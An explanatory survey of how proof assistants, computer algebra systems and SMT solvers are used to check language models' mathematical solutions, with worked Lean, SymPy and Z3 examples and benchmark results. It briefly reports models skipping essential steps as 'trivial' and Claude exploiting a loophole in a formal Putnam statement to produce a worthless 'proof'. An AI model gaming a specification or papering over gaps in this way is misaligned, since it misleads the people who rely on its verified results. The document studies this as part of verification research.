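# Checking language models' mathematics with proof assistants, computer algebra systems and SMT solvers

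## What does it mean to check a model's mathematics with a symbolic tool?

In a symbolic check of a language model's mathematics, one program writes and a different kind of program checks. The language model, here the solution generator, writes a solution to a problem. A person or another model puts that solution, or part of it, into a formal language, and a separate program with fixed rules tests the result. That program usually belongs to one of three families. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, checks every inference in a proof. A computer algebra system, such as SymPy or SageMath, manipulates and evaluates mathematical expressions. An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being things like arithmetic.)

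Comparing a model's final answer with an answer key takes much less work than checking its mathematics with a symbolic tool, and many benchmarks do this. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that this ignores the reasoning, whereas mathematicians typically reject a result that comes from faulty reasoning even when the answer is right.

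### Right answers from wrong arguments

A bad derivation can reach a correct answer, as when someone crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six ways this happens. They sorted the flawed solutions of a small model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. The most common fault, with 34 of 131 entries, was a transformation whose conditions the model never checked. For example, it divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but still reaches the right answer because the true solution is x = 2. In another 21 entries, the correct expression appeared after some confused steps, with no derivation.

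Larger models also reached some correct answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small model's correct answers had all relied on bad reasoning, and found the same flaw in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems were chosen as hard cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary problems.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used a less selective sample in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took problems from an existing final-answer benchmark, kept solutions whose answers were correct, and had people with olympiad-level training read the proofs. Three of the leading models of early 2025 had similar answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Just 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

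Newer models still have the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers for which frontier models got credit came from guessing, search or some other shortcut. The share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. They count a solution as a shortcut if it bypasses the skill the problem was meant to test, even if the solution is sound. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorization, so the search settles the question, and a symbolic checker ought to pass it. However, their automatic detector caught only about 61% of the shortcuts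 that human experts had flagged. The share of unsound arguments among right answers could therefore be higher or lower than their figures.

### Why reading the solution is not enough

An error in a proof can be hard to find by reading. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong claim in the middle of a proof can leave everything after it locally valid, with each line following from the one before. The conclusion then rests on a false claim that nothing in the text marks as wrong.

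Models rarely flag the weak point in their own solutions. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 contained an admission of failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early test on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, reports that o3-mini often labelled an essential step "trivial" and skipped it.

Careful readers also miss errors. When two Open Proof Corpus judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error. Language models are more biased towards accepting proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 888 machine-written proofs in university-level mathematics that experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected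 the most invalid proofs, 73.8%. The proofs were unusually deceptive, the kind for which a reader most needs help, because Kong and colleagues kept the ones on which a verifier model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

### What the three kinds of tool take in and give back

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the output guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a formal proof of it | Acceptance, or an error | The statement follows from the system's axioms and definitions, if the checking core is correct |
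| Computer algebra system | An expression or equation, and a command such as "simplify" or "solve" | Another expression, a number, a set of solutions | The result is right if the algorithm and its code are right; there is usually no proof to inspect |
| SMT solver | Formulas containing unknowns | "Satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown" | Satisfiable: suitable values exist, and the solver can usually supply them. Unsatisfiable: no such values exist, if the solver is correct. Unknown: nothing |

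Automated solvers often give up guaranteed soundness for power and speed, according to Lean's introductory tutorial. A proof assistant requires a justification for every step down to the axioms, which takes more work because a person or a model has to supply the proof.

### One small problem in all three

Suppose a solution generator is asked to find the positive roots of x² − 4 = 0. It writes that x² − 4 factors as (x − 2)(x + 2), so the roots are 2 and −2, and the only positive one is 2.

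In SymPy the check is a computation. Its function `solveset` returns the set of solutions within a chosen domain, and SymPy's *Solve an Equation Algebraically* shows how to restrict that domain to an interval. Here the interval carries the condition that x is positive (`oo` is SymPy's infinity):

```python
from sympy import Interval, S, oo, solveset
from sympy.abc import x

solveset(x**2 - 4, x, domain=S.Reals)               # {-2, 2}
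solveset(x**2 - 4, x, domain=Interval.open(0, oo))  # {2}
```

The checking program compares {2} with the generator's answer and finds a match. Without the interval, a correct answer would have looked incomplete.

An SMT solver looks for values that make formulas true, but the claim here is that something holds for every x, so the claim has to be restated. *Propositional Logic*, a chapter of a guide to Z3, explains that a formula is always true exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The user therefore asserts the hypotheses and the negated conclusion, and the solver searches for an x that satisfies all of them.

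```
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (= (- (* x x) 4.0) 0.0))   ; x is a root
(assert (> x 0.0))                 ; x is positive
(assert (not (= x 2.0)))           ; and yet x is not 2
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
```

"Unsat" means that no positive root other than 2 exists. It doesn't show that 2 is a root, because Z3 would also return "unsat" for an equation with no positive roots, such as x² + 4 = 0. Without the line that negates the conclusion, Z3 returns "sat", and the command `get-model`, which Microsoft's *Basic Commands* describes as the way to retrieve the values found, then gives x = 2. Together, the two runs show that 2 is the only positive root.

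Lean can put both halves into one theorem:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem positive_root (x : ℝ) :
    (x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 ∧ 0 < x) ↔ x = 2 := by
  constructor
  · rintro ⟨h, hx⟩
    nlinarith
  · rintro rfl
    norm_num
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if". The left-to-right direction of the theorem rules out every positive root except 2, and the right-to-left direction confirms that 2 is a positive root. An answer to "Find the roots" needs both directions.

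All three checks test only the generator's answer, not its argument. The Lean proof doesn't use the factorization, so Lean would still accept it if the generator had reached 2 through faulty reasoning. To check the argument as well, one has to translate it too, for instance by adding x² − 4 = (x − 2)(x + 2) as a claim with its own proof.

### Inside a proof assistant

The formal statement is the part of the theorem before `:=`, and the proof is the part after it. The commands in the proof, called tactics, each build a piece of it automatically. `constructor` splits the "if and only if" into its two directions. `nlinarith` proves the first direction by multiplying known equations and inequalities together until they contradict every alternative to x = 2. `norm_num` does the arithmetic for the second. The real numbers and these two arithmetic tactics come from Mathlib, the main community library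 of formalized mathematics for Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can use.

The tactics produce a proof term, a complete and very explicit record of the proof. In the type theory behind Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type. An early example in Lean's tutorial is a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". Its proof term is a function that takes a proof of "p and q" and returns the two parts in the other order. The system checks the proof by checking that the function's type matches the statement, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text to a function that takes a number.

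The kernel, a small program, does this checking and decides whether a proof is valid. The check doesn't depend on where the proof term came from. `nlinarith` is a complicated search procedure that may well contain bugs, but the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. Lean's reference manual concludes that faulty tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, and Rocq's manual extends the point to plug-ins by outside authors. This design, in which users need to trust only a small and clearly bounded piece of code, is called the de Bruijn criterion. A language model fits easily into it because the kernel can check the model's proofs like those from any other unreliable source.

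Lean and Isabelle guard against invalid proofs in different ways. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean can export its proof terms so that a different program can verify them without relying on the rest of Lean. Isabelle follows an older design, the LCF architecture, in which "theorem" is a protected data type. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create a value of that type. Paulson (2022) notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that this design produces no certificate for a sceptic to check independently, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel.

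### From solution to verdict

A checking system follows the same steps whichever tool it uses. It takes a solution, translates it into a form the tool can check, runs the check, and acts on the verdict. It may discard a bad solution, ask the generator to repair it, or reward the generator during training.

Translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal language was long the bottleneck in formal verification. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In autoformalization, a model does this translation. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe it as a bridge between the ambiguity of natural language and the strictness of formal verification. By October 2026, Hales was calling it "a practical reality".

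The verdict takes one of three forms. The solution is *confirmed* when Lean accepts the theorem, SymPy's solution set matches the answer, or Z3 finds the negated conclusion unsatisfiable after a separate run has shown that the hypotheses can hold. If the generator had answered 4, the answer would be *refuted*, because SymPy's solution set is {2} and Z3, given "x is not 4" as the negated conclusion, returns "sat" with the counterexample x = 2. A failed Lean proof script does not by itself refute an answer, because the same error appears when the statement is true but the tactic is too weak to prove it. Refuting an answer in Lean requires a proof of the statement's negation.

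Any other result is *inconclusive*, as when Z3 returns "unknown" or the search for a Lean proof runs out of time. Computer algebra systems can hide this outcome. SymPy's documentation gives the example of solving (x² − 1)(x⁵ + yx + 1) = 0 for x. `solveset` returns −1 and 1, together with an explicit leftover set for the factor it cannot solve. The older function `solve` returns only −1 and 1, with no sign that anything is missing. A checking program that treats this list as complete will produce a false rejection when a correct solution mentions the other roots. A program that counts every failed proof search as an error will also produce false rejections.

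A false acceptance, where a wrong solution passes, can come from the translation or the checker. Suppose the problem asks for all real roots of x² − 4 = 0 and the generator gives only 2. If the translation reads "if x = 2 then x² − 4 = 0", Lean will correctly accept this true statement, even though the solution omits −2. The checker can also be at fault, because kernels, solvers and algebra systems are programs and can have bugs. Lean's manual tells users to separate the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question of what the theorem means. The kernel can settle only the first question, because it never receives the solution in its original words.

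## How is a whole written solution turned into a formal proof?

A pipeline that checks a whole solution in a proof assistant usually extracts the final answer, writes a formal statement that contains it, translates the solution into an outline of a formal proof, and uses automated tools to prove the steps the outline skips. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) combined these steps in a method called Don't Trust: Verify (DTV). The language models it used are long out of date, but newer systems still follow much of the same plan.

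### Putting the answer into the statement

A proof assistant proves statements, so a question like "Is π irrational?" must first become "π is irrational". Most competition problems ask for a number that the problem text doesn't give, so DTV takes the answer from the solution and appends it to the problem.

One of the problems that Zhou and colleagues discuss concerns a herd of camels and dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps. Camels have two humps and dromedaries have one. How many dromedaries are there? If the solution's answer is 56, DTV adds "Show that it is 56" and asks a model to translate the result for Isabelle. With the variable names shortened, the model wrote:

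```
theorem
  fixes c d :: nat
  assumes "c + d = 180"
      and "2 * c + d = 304"
  shows "d = 56"
```

The first line after `theorem` declares two natural numbers, c camels and d dromedaries. The heads and the humps give one equation each. Subtracting the heads equation from the humps equation gives 124 camels, which leaves 56 dromedaries, so the theorem is true. A solution that mixed up the species and answered 124 would lead to the same theorem with `d = 124` at the end, which has no proof.

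### Why a literal translation fails

Translating a written solution sentence by sentence usually fails to prove the theorem formally, even when the solution is correct, because people leave out low-level steps that a proof assistant requires.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The written proof starts from 0 ≤ (a − 5/28)² and expands the square to get 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)². It then multiplies by 28 and simplifies, in one sentence, to get 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows. In the formal version, multiplying and simplifying takes three lines: one multiplies by 28, one rewrites (5/28)² as a product, and one works out the constant. Each line still needs a justification that Isabelle will accept.

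Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem with a formal proof sketch, an idea they credit to Freek Wiedijk. A sketch states the main intermediate claims in formal language and leaves their justifications blank. For the herd, it might look like this:

```
proof -
  have "c = 124" using assms <gap>
  then show "d = 56" using assms <gap>
qed
```

A language model writes the sketch after seeing a few examples of written proofs paired with their sketches. An automated prover then tries to fill each gap. Jiang and colleagues tried 11 common tactics first and then Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a claim to several external provers, including SMT solvers. If any gap remains unfilled, the attempt fails.

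"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" tests its method on 244 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems with formal statements. The automation alone proved 20.9% of them. With sketches based on human-written proofs it proved 39.3%, and with sketches based on proofs by Google's largest Minerva model, 38.9%. Without the automated provers, the 39.3% fell to 30.3%, which supports leaving the details to them.

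Draft, Sketch, and Prove used informal proofs to help find formal ones. People had already supplied the formal statements, and an informal proof could contain mistakes as long as it was useful. Zhou and colleagues instead used the sketch to judge the written solution, and they started without formal statements.

### Don't Trust: Verify

Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a model wrote 10 formal statements, each with one sketch, so a problem could have up to 640 formal versions. Isabelle checked them with Sledgehammer and the same 11 tactics. A solution counted as verified if any of its 10 versions passed. DTV then chose the most common answer among the verified solutions, or among all 64 if none was verified.

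Making ten attempts at translation reduces the risk that a bad translation will cause a correct solution to be rejected, but increases the risk that one will cause a wrong solution to be accepted. Zhou and colleagues therefore added two filters.

The first filter checks for vacuous statements, whose hypotheses contradict each other. If the translator gave every animal in the herd two humps, the hypotheses would be c + d = 180 and 2c + 2d = 304, which together imply 360 = 304. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Isabelle would accept either `d = 56` or `d = 124` as the conclusion. DTV therefore replaces the conclusion with `False` and runs the automation again. If the automation proves `False`, the hypotheses are contradictory and DTV discards the statement. The filter misses any contradiction that the automation is too weak to find.

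Some bad translations are consistent. If the translator drops the word "positive" from "find all positive roots of x² − 4 = 0", the wrong answer ±2 becomes provable. The second filter therefore uses the language model to check whether the formal statement is a faithful translation, and discards the statement if the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this filter keeps some unfaithful translations and discards some faithful ones.

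They tested DTV on two sets of grade-school word problems, GSM8K and MultiArith, and on three subjects from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They left out geometry and probability, which Isabelle supported poorly. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva wrote all the solutions behind these results:

| Problems | One solution | Majority vote | DTV, Minerva translates | DTV, GPT-3.5 writes the statements |
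|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| MultiArith | 85.7% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| MATH prealgebra | 34.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| MATH algebra | 33.3% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| MATH number theory | 12.2% | 23.7% | 31.9% | 36.1% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 12 points on GSM8K depended on using GPT-3.5 to write the formal statements. When Minerva did all the translating, the gain was 4.2 points. The better translator therefore added more than 7.8 points, which is more than the whole checking procedure added with Minerva alone.

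DTV also helped smaller solution generators more. The next table compares majority vote with DTV, with the 62-billion-parameter Minerva translating throughout:

| Problems | Minerva 8B | Minerva 62B | Minerva 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.7% → 48.4% | 67.2% → 71.4% | 75.6% → 78.8% |
| MATH number theory | 13.5% → 23.0% | 23.7% → 31.9% | 36.1% → 40.2% |
| MultiArith | 85.3% → 95.0% | 96.6% → 98.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% |

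The gains in the first column are slightly inflated. The smallest model was paired with a translator model almost eight times its size, and some of the improvement may come from the larger model's understanding of the problem.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DTV on the three MATH subjects with one component removed at a time. The share of problems it solved fell by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points without the vacuous-statement filter, by 0.9 to 2.6 points without the model's self-critique, and by 0.7 to 2.7 points without the sketch. In algebra, where DTV beat the majority vote by only one point, removing the sketch eliminated that gain.

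The small loss from dropping the sketch means that the automation could prove most of these statements without help from the written solution. One of the exceptions is a problem that gives the least common multiple of two numbers as 3720, their greatest common divisor as 8 and one of the numbers as 120, and asks for the other, which is 248. The automation couldn't prove this directly, but it succeeded once a sketch supplied the solution's first step, that the least common multiple times the greatest common divisor equals the product of the two numbers. Solutions that gave 248 without justification failed the check.

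### Later pipelines

DTV had to translate whatever prose the solution generator produced. In *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026) instead prompt the generator to write solutions that are easy to translate. The solution must be a chain of lemmas, each with one conclusion. A lemma may use only the problem's conditions, earlier lemmas and well-known or obvious facts, and a person should be able to prove it in about three to five formal steps. One small model translates the lemmas into Lean and another tries to prove them. A script then links the lemmas into a proof of the final claim.

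In automatic mode, the pipeline stops and returns a negative answer as soon as a translation doesn't compile or a proof fails. A negative answer can therefore mean either that the solution is wrong or that the pipeline could not check it. In interactive mode, a user can correct the translation, ask for another attempt or accept a fact without proof.

Sazonova and colleagues ran the automatic mode on 150 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, after removing most of those that were nearly impossible to formalize or prove. Of the solutions it accepted, 98.4% were good, but it accepted only 60.9% of the good ones. Many false rejections came from small skipped steps or missing types, as when a lemma goes from 3x = 9 to x = 3 without specifying what kind of number x is. The 60.9% is not a firm figure, because a good solution has to be "well-explained", which they define partly by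 whether the pipeline can prove and link the lemmas.

An earlier test used 200 solutions to easy problems, 50 of them good. The other 150 contained errors, lacked explanation or belonged to a different problem. After the team split the texts into lemmas, the pipeline approved 43 of the good solutions and none of the others. A Qwen model that only read the solutions approved all 50 good ones and 85 of the others.

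Other pipelines ignore the written argument. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) translates only the question and the answer into Lean, and a prover model searches for its own proof. It then chooses the most common verified answer, but if that answer has too few votes, it uses the most common answer overall, because a mistranslation may have produced the proof. The gains were modest. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 36.4% for Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, and by about one point for two stronger generators whose answers were already ranked by a reward model (a model trained to score solutions). The reported 8.33% improvement on the AMC-23 competition set is a rise from 30.0% to 32.5%, or one more problem out of 40.

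A pipeline can confirm more answers if it checks only the answer and not the argument. Sazonova and colleagues tried an answer-only version of their system, which gave the prover the written solution only as a hint, and it confirmed about seven more answers on the 150 problems.

An answer-only check depends heavily on the formal statement. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, ran one on 378 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Lean proved at least one candidate answer for only 28% of the problems. After checking 45 examples by hand, they estimated that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one Lean statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which omits the problem's conditions. Replacing the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B,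 a specialized prover model from 2025, raised the share of problems with at least one proved answer from 28% to 79%.

Their results also show a danger in voting only among verified solutions, as DTV does. When the proved answers accounted for at least three quarters of the sampled solutions, the leading proved answer was right 96% of the time. When they accounted for less than a quarter, it was right 20% of the time, though only about ten problems with a proof fell into that group. In those cases, a rare answer whose translation happened to be provable can beat a common answer that was never checked in Lean. Bourigault and colleagues therefore treat an unproved answer as unresolved rather than wrong.

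Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, try to catch unfaithful Lean statements before attempting a proof. A judge model compares each statement with the problem and the proposed answer. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem, and it should pass a statement that faithfully expresses a wrong answer, since Lean can block that answer later. If a proof attempt fails, the judge model decides where the fault lies, and the system returns the work to the solution generator for faulty mathematics or to the prover for faulty Lean code.

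With each of four solution generators, Magenta found and proved the correct answer to all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. The smallest generator, K2-Horizon-7B, scored 74.2% by itself, but it had only one try per problem, while Magenta had many.

The statement judge made a large difference. When Leang and colleagues switched it off in a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, 5 of the 11 answers with an accepted proof were wrong. With the judge on, the system proved 19 answers, all of them right. DTV's self-critique filter, by contrast, had added less than three points. One likely reason for the difference is that DTV's vote over many solutions could outweigh a bad translation, whereas Magenta returns the first answer it can prove.

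Proof sketches are also still in use. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a Lean system that breaks a proof into subgoals and uses a model to check whether each one is mathematically correct. Leang and colleagues cite it as solving 99.2% of miniF2F, the benchmark on which Jiang and colleagues reached 39.3%.

### Work in Rocq

Language-model researchers have given Rocq much less attention than Lean, and the Rocq work closest to these pipelines starts from a formal statement rather than a finished solution. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and it proved 10. The method resembles a sketch on a larger scale, with a coordinating agent that wrote proof strategies in ordinary language and passed them to 141 subagents, 55 of which worked mainly on proving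 lemmas.

Claude's first proof of problem A3 was worthless because the formal statement had a loophole. In the problem's game, a player with no legal move loses, but the statement allowed a strategy that never moves. Such a strategy is trivially compatible with any game, and Claude used it to "prove" that the second player wins. When asked to close the loophole, Claude spent about nine hours on a strengthened statement before concluding that the formulation was flawed. Baudart and colleagues then pointed Claude to a version that requires the current player to exhibit a valid move, and it found a real proof in about an hour.

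Other researchers are improving the automation that fills the gaps. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) presents QUARRY, which builds on CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer, and breaks goals into easier pieces. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), a redesigned set of Rocq tools raised Claude Sonnet's success rate on the Rocq version of miniF2F from 72% to 80%.

### What an accepted proof says about the written argument

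An accepted proof of a faithful statement confirms the answer, but the written argument can still be wrong.

Suppose a solution to the herd problem subtracts 180 from 304, gets 134 camels by mistake, and still concludes that there are 56 dromedaries. A faithful sketch would include the line `c = 134`. Isabelle can't prove that line, so the solution rightly fails. But if the translator leaves the line out or changes 134 to 124, the automation can prove `d = 56` from the two equations, and the flawed solution passes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this kind of repair "silent correction" and report it in many translation systems.

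On easy problems, the automation may prove the theorem without using the solution. On ten very easy problems that Sazonova and colleagues included, only 82.2% of the accepted solutions were good, compared with 98.4% on their main set. They attribute such false acceptances to Lean's ability to prove the theorem even when the solution has no usable structure.

Even a sketch that includes every written step may not follow the written reasoning. Lean's `have` command introduces an intermediate claim, and *ProofFlow* (2025) notes that the proof of that claim can use everything established so far. The automation can therefore prove a step from facts that the solution didn't use there, so a bad inference can pass because its conclusion is true. ProofFlow turns each step into a separate lemma that lists the earlier results it depends on. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) takes a similar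 approach to Euclidean geometry, splitting the written proof into segments and formalizing them in Lean. It fills in omitted steps without changing the proof's structure.

Leang and colleagues instruct Magenta's prover to follow the supplied solution and not to replace or repair its mathematics. With K2-Horizon-7B generating the solutions, the system produced accepted proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the researchers still found gaps between the written explanations and the formal proofs. They added a final judge that compares the two and sends incomplete explanations back. The judge is another language model, so its verdict lacks the guarantee that the kernel provides for the formal proofs.

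## Can each step be checked on its own?

To test the written argument and not just the answer, some systems check it one step at a time. They split the solution into steps, state each step as a small theorem with the earlier results as hypotheses, and try to prove each theorem separately. Suppose a solution to the herd problem first finds 124 camels and then 56 dromedaries. In Lean it becomes two theorems:

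```lean
import Mathlib

theorem step_1 (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180)
    (humps : 2 * c + d = 304) : c = 124 := by omega

theorem step_2 (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180)
    (camels : c = 124) : d = 56 := by omega
```

The tactic `omega` handles this kind of whole-number arithmetic. If the solution had given 134 camels, the first theorem would be false, and its failed proof would show where the solution went wrong. Small theorems are also easier to prove than whole problems. But every step needs its own translation, and any translation can be wrong.

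### Scoring a finished solution

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, used step checks to choose among finished solutions. A language model split each solution into steps, GPT-4o translated the steps into Lean, and a prover model tried to prove them. Each step ended in one of four states:

- it needed no check, for example because it only repeated something
- the translation failed
- the translation succeeded and the prover found a proof
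- the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof

In one of their problems, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The solution's last step gives the original price as $36. GPT-4o turned this step into a theorem stating that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36.

A correct step can fail because of a bad translation or a weak prover, so Safe doesn't reject a solution over one failed step. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns the list of states into a score between 0 and 1. It receives only the states, not the mathematics, and has learned which patterns of states tend to go with correct answers. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were generally enough to train it. Safe then takes a weighted product of this score and one from a reward model, which estimates from the solution's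 text whether it will reach a correct answer.

In the tests, each solution generator wrote five solutions per problem and the system kept the one with the highest score. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems answered correctly:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean states alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
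| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

With Llama 3.1, Safe beat the best single reward model by 1.9 points. But Safe combines two scores, so a fairer comparison is with a pair of reward models, which it beat by only 0.4 points. The lead was largest with DeepSeek-Math, at 2.3 points. The Lean states alone beat majority voting with three of the four generators, so they do carry information, but they didn't add much more than a second reward model would have. All four generators date from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

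Liu and colleagues also built a dataset called FormalStep from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 other MATH problems. The solutions contained 43,652 steps, of which 30,809 became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 81.2% of those statements, or about 57% of all the steps. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the statements as matching their steps well.

A proved step was only weak evidence that the solution reached the right answer. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with correct answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proofs failed. Some proved steps will inevitably come from solutions with wrong answers, because a solution with one bad step can contain many good ones.

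### Checking while the model reasons

Safe's verdicts come too late to change the solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, instead let the solution generator call the checker while it is still working. Its instructions are to submit every critical step, along with the context that the step depends on. HERMES then does the following:

1. It searches a memory of steps that it has already proved and adds the three most relevant ones as hypotheses.
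2. A translator model writes a Lean statement, with up to four attempts. The statement must compile. The system also puts it back into ordinary language, and the generator compares this back-translation with the original step.
3. A prover model attempts both the statement and its negation, up to four times each.
4. The generator receives one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or verification failure. Correct steps go into the memory.

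After an "incorrect" verdict, the generator should revise the step. After a verification failure, it can try another approach or continue with caution.

One example asks for the solutions of sin(arctan x + arccot(1/x)) = 1/3. For positive x, arccot(1/x) equals arctan x. For negative x, it equals arctan x + π if arccot takes values between 0 and π. The generator was at risk of using the first identity for negative x too. Ospanov and colleagues credit the checker with steering the model to the correct identity, which gives two additional solutions, −3 + 2√2 and −3 − 2√2.

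They tested HERMES with three generators on four benchmarks. CollegeMath has college-level problems, HARDMath2 has difficult problems in applied mathematics, and AIME'25 is a 2025 competition for strong high-school students. Each cell below gives three accuracies in percent: the generator's single solution, the solution the reward model Skywork rated best out of five, and a single solution with HERMES.

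| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 / 91.0 / 91.2 | 95.8 / 96.8 / 97.2 | 95.8 / 97.4 / 98.4 |
| AIME'25 | 20.0 / 30.0 / 30.0 | 63.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 | 50.0 / 53.3 / 70.0 |
| CollegeMath | 69.1 / 72.0 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 76.1 / 78.9 | 79.8 / 80.4 / 83.3 |
| HARDMath2 | 4.3 / 5.7 / 6.6 | 23.2 / 29.4 / 31.3 | 25.6 / 30.8 / 33.6 |

In every cell, HERMES also beat both Safe and a version of Safe upgraded with the same translator and prover. It generated fewer tokens in total than the methods that sample five solutions.

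The most impressive-looking results are on AIME'25, which has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The abstract's "up to a 40% accuracy improvement" refers to DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 50% to 70%, a difference of six problems. HERMES's lead over Skywork with o3-mini is one problem.

Ospanov and colleagues repeated the AIME tests five times, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gain from HERMES persisted. Its average rose from 49.3% to 74.7%, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 5.4 points. The gain for o3-mini shrank from 23 points to 13, because its average without HERMES was 71.3%, compared with 63.3% in the main table. Qwen3-8B averaged 28.0% with HERMES and 30.7% with Skywork choosing among five solutions. The repeats show how much scores vary between runs, but they all use the same 30 problems, so they don't show how HERMES would do on others.

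The generators were also limited to 15 minutes and 8,192 tokens per problem. The token limit included the prompt and is small for a model that reasons at length, so the base models probably ran out of tokens on some problems they could otherwise have solved. Part of HERMES's gain may come from handing work to a separate translator and prover rather than from catching errors. Leang and colleagues report that three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each answered all 30 problems correctly in one attempt, so HERMES could not raise their scores on this benchmark.

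### Which parts of HERMES matter

Ospanov and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the generator:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.4% | 66.7% |
| Without the memory | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| Without the prover model | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| Without either | 93.0% | 50.0% |

On AIME, the system solved two fewer problems without the memory and five fewer without the prover model. Without the prover, it relied on Lean's built-in tactics, and the checker brought little or no benefit. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone averaged 95.6% on MATH-500 and 48.0% on AIME over five runs.

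A checker with a poor translator can be worse than no checker. The HERMES paper's counts by topic imply that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 23% on HARDMath2 without a checker. When HERMES had only one attempt at translating each step, the model scored between 15% and 17%, however many attempts the prover had. One likely reason for the drop is that failed checks used up the model's limited budget or led it to abandon good steps. With four attempts at both translation and proof, the model scored 30.3%.

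### How often are all the translations right?

People also audited HERMES's translations. They labelled 100 steps from DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions, half with a proof and half without:

| | MATH-500 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: translated steps that the prover proved | 87% | 76% |
| Steps with a faithful translation | 86% | 80% |
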